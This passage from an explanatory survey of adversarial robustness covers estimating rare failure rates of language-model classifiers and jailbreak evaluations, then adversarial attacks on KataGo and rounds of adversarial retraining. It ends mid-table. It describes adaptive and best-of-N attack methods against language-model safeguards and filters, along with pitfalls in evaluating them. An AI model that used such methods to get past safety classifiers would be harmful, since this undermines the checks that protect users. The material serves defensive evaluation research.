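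Researchers have often fitted a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this fails with small samples. The points on the curve come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also follow a power law only at values of k beyond the sample. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculate the curve from that, which gave more accurate predictions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies the same method to attacks on language models.

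The method assumes independent tries with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each reply. The fitted curve will also eventually be too high if the classifier never fails on some openings, because a beta distribution gives every opening some chance of failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the highest scores. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n queries. On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 story openings lets an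 injury through once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. That shrinks −log p by a quarter, and shrinking it by a quarter twice more gives a forecast of about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the rest of the tail follows the shape of the ten highest test scores. It fails if one opening in 50,000 triggers a separate blind spot, because the scores of the other openings show no sign of it.

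A tester can also estimate a low probability directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of small language models with one to four layers. The tokens' true rates, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimate could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

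Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an altered story generator gets an injury past the toy classifier once in 100 tries, and each such sentence is 1,000 times as likely from the altered generator as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues applied the idea to full answers from larger models by altering a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

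Importance sampling doesn't work when the altered distribution doesn't produce the failure either, because the estimate is then zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this often happened for the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's tests. A zero estimate may therefore mean only that the search failed.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no example of the failure. It splits each of n internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the event. To show why it helps not to need an example, they describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the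 output as random. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates rates, most of all for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu propose breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a chance of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. Their estimates were less biased but varied more, and they depend on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best estimator depends on how much each kind of error matters. An underestimate is usually worse for someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, which favours the method that errs high. None of these direct estimates has yet covered anything like a full classifier facing realistic text. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and Angell and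 colleagues kept each request fixed.

### How a weak search gives false comfort

A fixed set of attacks mostly measures whether the defence's developers had seen similar ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In a control test on a model with no added defence, a fixed attack template never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. If a template fails even without the defence, its failure against a defended model is not evidence that the defence works. Test reports therefore need to include the success rate of the same attacks on an unprotected system and explain what the testers changed after studying the defence.

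Gradient search makes a classifier look safer than it is when the gradients carry no signal. If the toy classifier rounded its scores to 0 or 1, almost no small change would affect the score, so the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere and the search would pick changes at random. One sign of this problem is that gradient search does no better than random replacement. Another is that it still fails when the tester drops the requirement that the sentence describe someone getting hurt, since any harmless sentence should then pass.

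It is also suspicious if an attack with access to the weights does worse than one without, because an attacker with that access can always choose not to use it. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests to the open model Qwen3-4B in ten steps, while rewriting by another language model succeeded on 98%. On a version of the model with extra safety training, gradient search succeeded on 67% and rewriting on 75%. The choice of search can therefore reverse a comparison between two systems, since the safety training appeared to make the model less robust when tested with gradient search but more robust when tested with rewriting.

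A faulty judge can create a false difference between systems. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. This gave success rates of 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. But the list of phrases used straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 successes counted on Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals, which accounts for 19.6 points of the 24-point gap. A language model used as a judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%, although the researchers had not yet checked it properly against human labels either. Readers should look for the judge's error rates on each system separately, and for evidence that someone read a sample of both the successes and the failures.

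Stopping a search too early misses failures that a patient attacker would find. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%, a ten-point gap between models that had looked equally safe. The clearest sign that a search stopped too early is a success curve that is still rising at the end. A flat curve is better evidence that the search ran long enough, but only if several runs from different starting points level off at about the same height.

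Long searches also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. Such errors could explain some of the rise that Angell and colleagues measured, so results like this need a human check of the requests where the judge marked only one or two answers as harmful.

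## Finding a blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Games are convenient for finding blind spots because the rules determine who won, so no fallible judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete with each other. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze a trained runner and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained this way to make one particular opponent fail, without being good at the game in general, and the fixed opponent is its victim.

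The new blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position rather than blocking, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. This adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a new adversary beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by tripping it.

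These robots were clumsy, however, and a much better player might not have had such a gap. The method was also less effective in a sumo game, where the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of three humanoid victims and did badly against four-legged robots. To find out whether the victims lost because they were weak, researchers needed a victim that was indisputably strong.

### Go and KataGo

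In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. The game ends after two passes in a row, and the player who holds more of the board wins.

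Players usually capture stones by surrounding them, and if the surrounding stones connect all the way around, they form a ring. The opponent can trap the ring between the stones inside it and more stones outside, and the ring's owner must then act in time to save it. Because such rings are large, losing one usually means losing the game.

KataGo, first published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network has two main output branches, called the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates the probability of winning from the current position.

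Before each move, KataGo also looks ahead with a tree search. The search follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and starts again. At each position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search takes the move to the position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) ÷ (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined from c onwards, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo tends to play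 the move it has explored most. Its number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the policy network towards the moves the search favoured and the value network towards the game results. An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and real self-play should at least expose any weakness that is easy to find. Go therefore looked like a favourable case for robustness.

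### Training an adversary against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the Go program KataGo by adapting its training method. They estimated that the version they chose played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman when it searched more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated its rating at more than 600 points above the best human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. They extrapolated these estimates from matches between programs, but the attack also succeeded when KataGo used far more than 512 visits.

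The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

To look ahead, the adversary had to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own policy network for this, because its opponent is a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues' search instead ran KataGo's network whenever it reached KataGo's turn, and sampled a move from the network's probabilities. This requires only gray-box access, but it ignores KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns. The researchers used it only in limited tests, because it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

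The adversary's network was much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and it started from random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo's weights would have required more access than the threat model allowed, and might simply have produced a stronger Go player. But a network with random weights loses every game to KataGo, which gives it little indication of which moves to prefer. The researchers therefore kept a feature of KataGo's training that makes the network predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so that it could learn even from lost games. They also used a curriculum, in which the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one when it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it then faced the latest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits, and in those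 stages it had to win 75% of games before moving on.

Anyone could in principle beat KataGo by spending longer training a better Go program, so Wang and colleagues judged an attack by both its win rate and the computation it used.

### The passing trick

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against the latest version without search.

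The adversary won by securing one corner and scattering stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed as if the game were over, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The rules used count every stone still on the board as alive, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points, but KataGo lost by 86 one move later.

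KataGo misjudged the game it was playing, although human players might object that it had really won. At the end of a game, people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them, which would have cleared the scattered stones. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo receives the rules as an input, had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and was playing with its optional adjustments for human games switched off. But the weakness was shallow, and the adversary could no longer exploit it once KataGo used 32 visits or more.

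The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched version. But the patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program often could not. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched version consistently, though it lost to the original KataGo.

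### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary learned to capture rings of stones. This method, called the cyclic attack, also works on KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout these tests.

| KataGo's settings | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
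| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet its exploitability in these results is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. With ten million visits, it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 84%. Chance could explain the drop from 82% but not the drop from 97.3%.

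Training the adversary took 2,223 V100-days, about a hundred times as much computation as the passing trick and 14% as much as training KataGo. The true share is probably a little lower, because the estimate for KataGo is a minimum. Much of the computation went to running victims with heavy search, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

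A Go expert on the team analysed one typical game move by move. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly closed in on the surrounding stones from outside while luring KataGo into connecting them in a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person might find after a few months of play, but it played elsewhere and lost the game. In games like this, KataGo's value network typically puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

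The adversary depends entirely on that capture to win. The team's web page *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

### Why more search helps only slowly

Wang and colleagues tested whether search helps KataGo judge rings correctly or only makes KataGo harder for the adversary to predict. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions, so search does improve its judgement.

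Those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against light search. The fully trained adversary set longer traps. In samples of 25 games, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers also took five such positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits for each.

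The search formula suggests why. The search uses the network both to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search can probably correct the mistake only by reaching the capture, through moves that the network rates poorly. Each additional move before the capture multiplies the number of lines to examine.

Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. They too let their search query the victim's policy. According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could not test AlphaZero directly because it is proprietary, and their estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from one of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman, depending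 on which known player or program they used for comparison. The KataGo results don't have this uncertainty, because the attack still worked at settings far beyond human strength.

### Why this is a blind spot and not better play

A high win rate could also mean that training the adversary was a more efficient way to produce a superior Go player. Wang and colleagues checked this by matching it against people. A Go novice beat both adversaries, winning two games against the cyclic one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

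Beginners therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can fit these results, so KataGo's rating is little guide to how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. The games against people have one flaw as evidence, because the adversary's search predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

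The cyclic adversary also wasn't winning by looking further ahead. Its results did not improve when it was given more than 600 visits, and may have got slightly worse. Playing oddly was not enough to beat KataGo either. The researchers wrote simple programs that played at random, worked along the edges, spiralled inwards or mirrored KataGo's moves. All did badly against the original KataGo once it had at least four visits, and against the patched version even when it used no search.

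A much weaker early version of KataGo held up better against the finished adversary than the latest version did. The team's Go expert suspects that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the threatened group, and not that it judged the positions more accurately. As KataGo became more skilled, it lost this wasteful habit and the protection it sometimes gave.

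### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's.

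Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer by studying the adversary's games. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the public server, a version of KataGo run by other people. He also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win practically every game against any normal opponent. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

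These wins show that the weakness lies in a general kind of position. People adapted the attack to other programs and starting positions, which they could not have done if the adversary had only memorised a sequence of moves that confused one network. The human players also had no access to the programs' networks and played few games against them. The weakness was easy to use once someone had described it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in the years that enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it.

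### A local rule that fails on rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed an explanation. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, so the network needs many layers to pass information along a large group and judge whether it is safe. Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total along the group. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total from one side and passes the result to the other.

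This works if the group has no loops, because each liberty then enters a given total only once. In a ring, the running total can go round and include the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has 20 stones, each next to a different empty point. It has 20 liberties, but after 40 steps a total travelling in one direction would reach 40, making the ring look far safer than it is. A rule that worked for rings would have to track where each liberty came from, which would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn such a rule.

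The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions to break the ring. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement consistently goes away when the surrounding stones no longer link up, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits by changing the colour of one or two stones. The best next move and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few channels of the 26th layer. Wu also checked Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. After KataGo's developers began starting a small share of training games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed sharply within two months, as one would expect if the cause was a lack of examples.

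None of this shows that the network literally counts liberties twice. The channels show where in the network the evaluations diverge, but not what it computes there, and a hand-written routine already gives KataGo some liberty counts. Wu was more than 70% confident in his general explanation, that the network passes information locally and had too few examples to learn from, but he allowed that the details could be wrong. A later result counts against the part about local information. The team's summary page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the cyclic attack also works against a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly.

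The shortage of examples is therefore the better-supported part of the explanation, and it also suggests why self-play did not correct the mistake. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. Neither is likely to trap one on purpose, so games that would reveal the error are rare.

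## Retraining on the failures found and attacking again

The usual repair for a blind spot is adversarial training. In a full test of the repair, someone attacks a frozen version of the system and collects failures, the developer trains on them, and someone then attacks the retrained version with a method that can adapt to it. Replaying the old attack shows only whether the system learned from those examples. In Go, the patch stopped the passing attack, but the next adversary that Wang and colleagues trained found the cyclic attack.

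*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes this full test for three defences. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries using Wang and colleagues' method, with the same gray-box access, and gave each 600 visits per move.

| Defence | Attack | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's | Program's visits | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
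| | | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| | | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. An attacker who already has that earlier adversary needs much less compute.

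### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers made the first of these repairs in December 2022, when they set 0.08% of the program's training games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played these positions out against itself and learned from the results which side had really been winning. As online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

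*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that, after retraining, the May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They trained the cyclic adversary for another 1,098 V100-days, switching to newer versions of KataGo as the developers released them. The resulting adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary had varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had stopped many versions of the attack from working and left only a narrow one.

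In early 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training games. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, starting from an earlier one. The additional training took 293 V100-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 version of KataGo. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by drawing KataGo into larger, more oblong rings. The cyclic adversary's low win rate had therefore understated how vulnerable KataGo still was. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it, so more training would probably have raised it further.

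This last adversary also beat older versions of KataGo. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, more than the adversary trained to beat that version did. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before the 2024 retraining, which failed to remove it.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 version also had a weakness that did not involve rings. KataGo would sometimes give the adversary two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the rules forbade that recapture because it would have repeated an earlier board position. The adversary could then use its next move to rescue a group that should have been dead. The mistake is odd because the network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

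Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, which they hoped would encourage it to explore. The new adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, although KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. Its win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. The adversary gains an advantage within a few moves of the gift, so a deeper search can detect the danger. A cyclic trap can take much longer to close, which makes it harder to find by search.

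After KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. It had never won a game against the original KataGo either, even at four visits. But the developer found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The adversary had apparently learned to lead one particular version into positions that others would also have misjudged, so an attack can fail against a program that shares the weakness.

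### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks people have noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the cycle, starting from the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate levelled off, then trained a new adversary against the result. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Even so, it lost some strength. The ninth-round version was still superhuman, but the original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

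Each retrained version beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data still included games against them. Yet its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were poor Go players. The last adversary, trained against the ninth version, won 42% of games against that version at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512.

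That adversary had an advantage because it descended from adversaries trained against every earlier version. An outside attacker would probably see only the finished program. To simulate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the ninth version alone, again starting from the early adversary that did not attack rings. It still learned to attack them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its training stalled. A second fresh adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

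These adversaries searched slightly more than KataGo did at 512 visits, but the extra search does not explain their success. The two fresh adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games when they were limited to 64 visits.

The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against a new attacker with a modest compute budget, provided that KataGo searched heavily. The amount of protection is uncertain because progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred V100-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. The last adversary in the series proves that such strategies still existed against the ninth version.

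The series also shows how a weak attack can make a defence look strong. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever KataGo used 16 visits or more, and a developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have declared success. But the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of KataGo, including the versions from those three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had probably become stuck during training.

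Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100-days and retraining KataGo took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Once an attack is known, removing it takes relatively little compute. This helps the defender if few attacks remain, but a defender who wants to remove them all has to spend the compute to find each one, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. The ratio also depends on how efficiently the researchers searched for attacks. They estimate that a better choice of opponents in the fourth round would have saved 420 V100-days.

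### Changing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained the new program from scratch for 563 V100-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits and is superhuman with 65,536.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 V100-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This was the only attack that used more total computation than its target's training, mainly because the transformer's training was so short. Kellin Pelrine, who had carried out the earlier attack by hand, also beat the transformer and found this the easiest of the new attacks to copy.

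The transformer has only 16 layers and might be too shallow to follow a long ring, so Tseng and colleagues tested it on an 11-by-11 board, where rings are shorter. They set up a position that Black was winning, but with 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White less than 2%. This makes lack of depth a less likely explanation for the mistake, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

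Further ordinary training didn't help either. As the transformer became stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant to the attack.

Combining the two designs may help more. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It played better than a convolutional network of similar size, and it significantly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of known cyclic positions. Those positions came from attacks on KataGo, so the result does not show how the hybrid would perform against an adversary trained to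 beat it.

KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026, and its developers describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries. The 2024 experiment is weak evidence of how they would perform, because its transformer played worse than a convolutional network using the same amount of computation.

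### One flaw or many

Nearly all the successful attacks on KataGo involved rings, or cyclic groups. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer pointed out that this was true of both the first fresh adversary's attack and the one on the transformer. He doubted that the particular variant each adversary found meant much. On this view, researchers have repeatedly found the same blind spot, rings, and only one other, gifts.

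Training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the underlying flaws, if there are only a few. Tseng and colleagues consider this possible, since each fixed attack took little compute to stop. They suggest finding ways to train varied adversaries with less compute, using training methods that get more out of each example, training against a whole population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

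But if all these attacks exploit one flaw, it is more troubling that retraining has not fixed it. A person who has learned to handle one kind of ring can handle the others. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the adversary's small group inside it. KataGo had encountered many examples by May 2024, and the program in the nine-round experiment had played against eight successive cyclic adversaries after the original. Both learned to defend against the versions they had faced, but neither learned the general rule.

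The defences did make some attacks require more compute. Against the ninth version at 4,096 visits, neither fresh adversary came close to matching the original adversary's success against the original KataGo. But at 256 visits, the first fresh adversary passed a 60% win rate after about 500 V100-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to do so against the original KataGo. The additional training needed to beat KataGo also fell from 1,098 V100-days in December 2023 to 293 in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to a slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack in the earlier run, so it does not show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

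### Retraining a text filter against human testers

Text classifiers went through a similar cycle before the Go experiments. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research retrained their filter for injuries in stories three times. They first added 1,492 examples from contractors who had tried to get injuries past it by hand. They then had GPT-3, a language model, paraphrase the successful attempts, and added 12,514 paraphrases that the filter still let through. In the last round, they added 4,904 examples that contractors had written with the help of highlighted words and suggested replacements. Each time, they removed the same number of ordinary examples, keeping the total at 166,210 so that any improvement came from the choice of examples.

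Contractors then attacked all four versions again without knowing which one they faced. They took about twice as long to find a failure in the most heavily retrained version as in the original, with or without the tools. Without the tools, they took 2.2 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The contractors made new attacks and could adapt them to each version, but these were the same kind of attack that had produced the training examples.

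Examples that fooled the most retrained filter usually fooled the earlier versions too, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start, as with KataGo's larger rings. They did seem milder, since one researcher who rated ten failures from each version, without knowing which version they came from, gave lower severity scores to those from the retrained filters. In the worst example from the original filter, a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final version only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

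The filter missed few injuries in ordinary text, and retraining did not measurably change that. The researchers had set very strict thresholds, so all four versions of the filter blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can propose another sentence when one is blocked, but few chatbot users would accept so many blocked answers.

Four months after the paper, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a more sober assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal, that retraining had not reduced the rate of random failures, and that some highly egregious failures remained. He did not think this proved that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could also explain the results. The filter had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger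 models to make far fewer errors, though they thought the basic problem would remain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the method than about what a current classifier would miss.

### Which attacks retraining stops

Ziegler and colleagues retrained and tested their filter on similar attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) examines whether training on one kind of attack protects against others. It covers three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages that match a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate answers so that developers can train chatbots to write better ones. Reward models are the closest of the three to output classifiers because they judge a complete answer in the context of a prompt.

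The researchers avoided having to define harm. For most attacks on reward models, they took an answer people had rejected and edited it until it scored higher than the answer people preferred. They tried random edits to characters and words, replacements chosen with the model's gradients, and replacements suggested by another language model. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any increase in its score as a failure.

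For most kinds of retraining, they added a penalty whenever an altered text x′ scored higher than the original x. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

ordinary error + w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

where s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and a combination of all these methods. The table gives attack success rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters. In brackets is the average number of edits the attack needed, counting each failed attack as 512.

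| Additional training | Random edits | Gradient-chosen replacements | Language-model replacements | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
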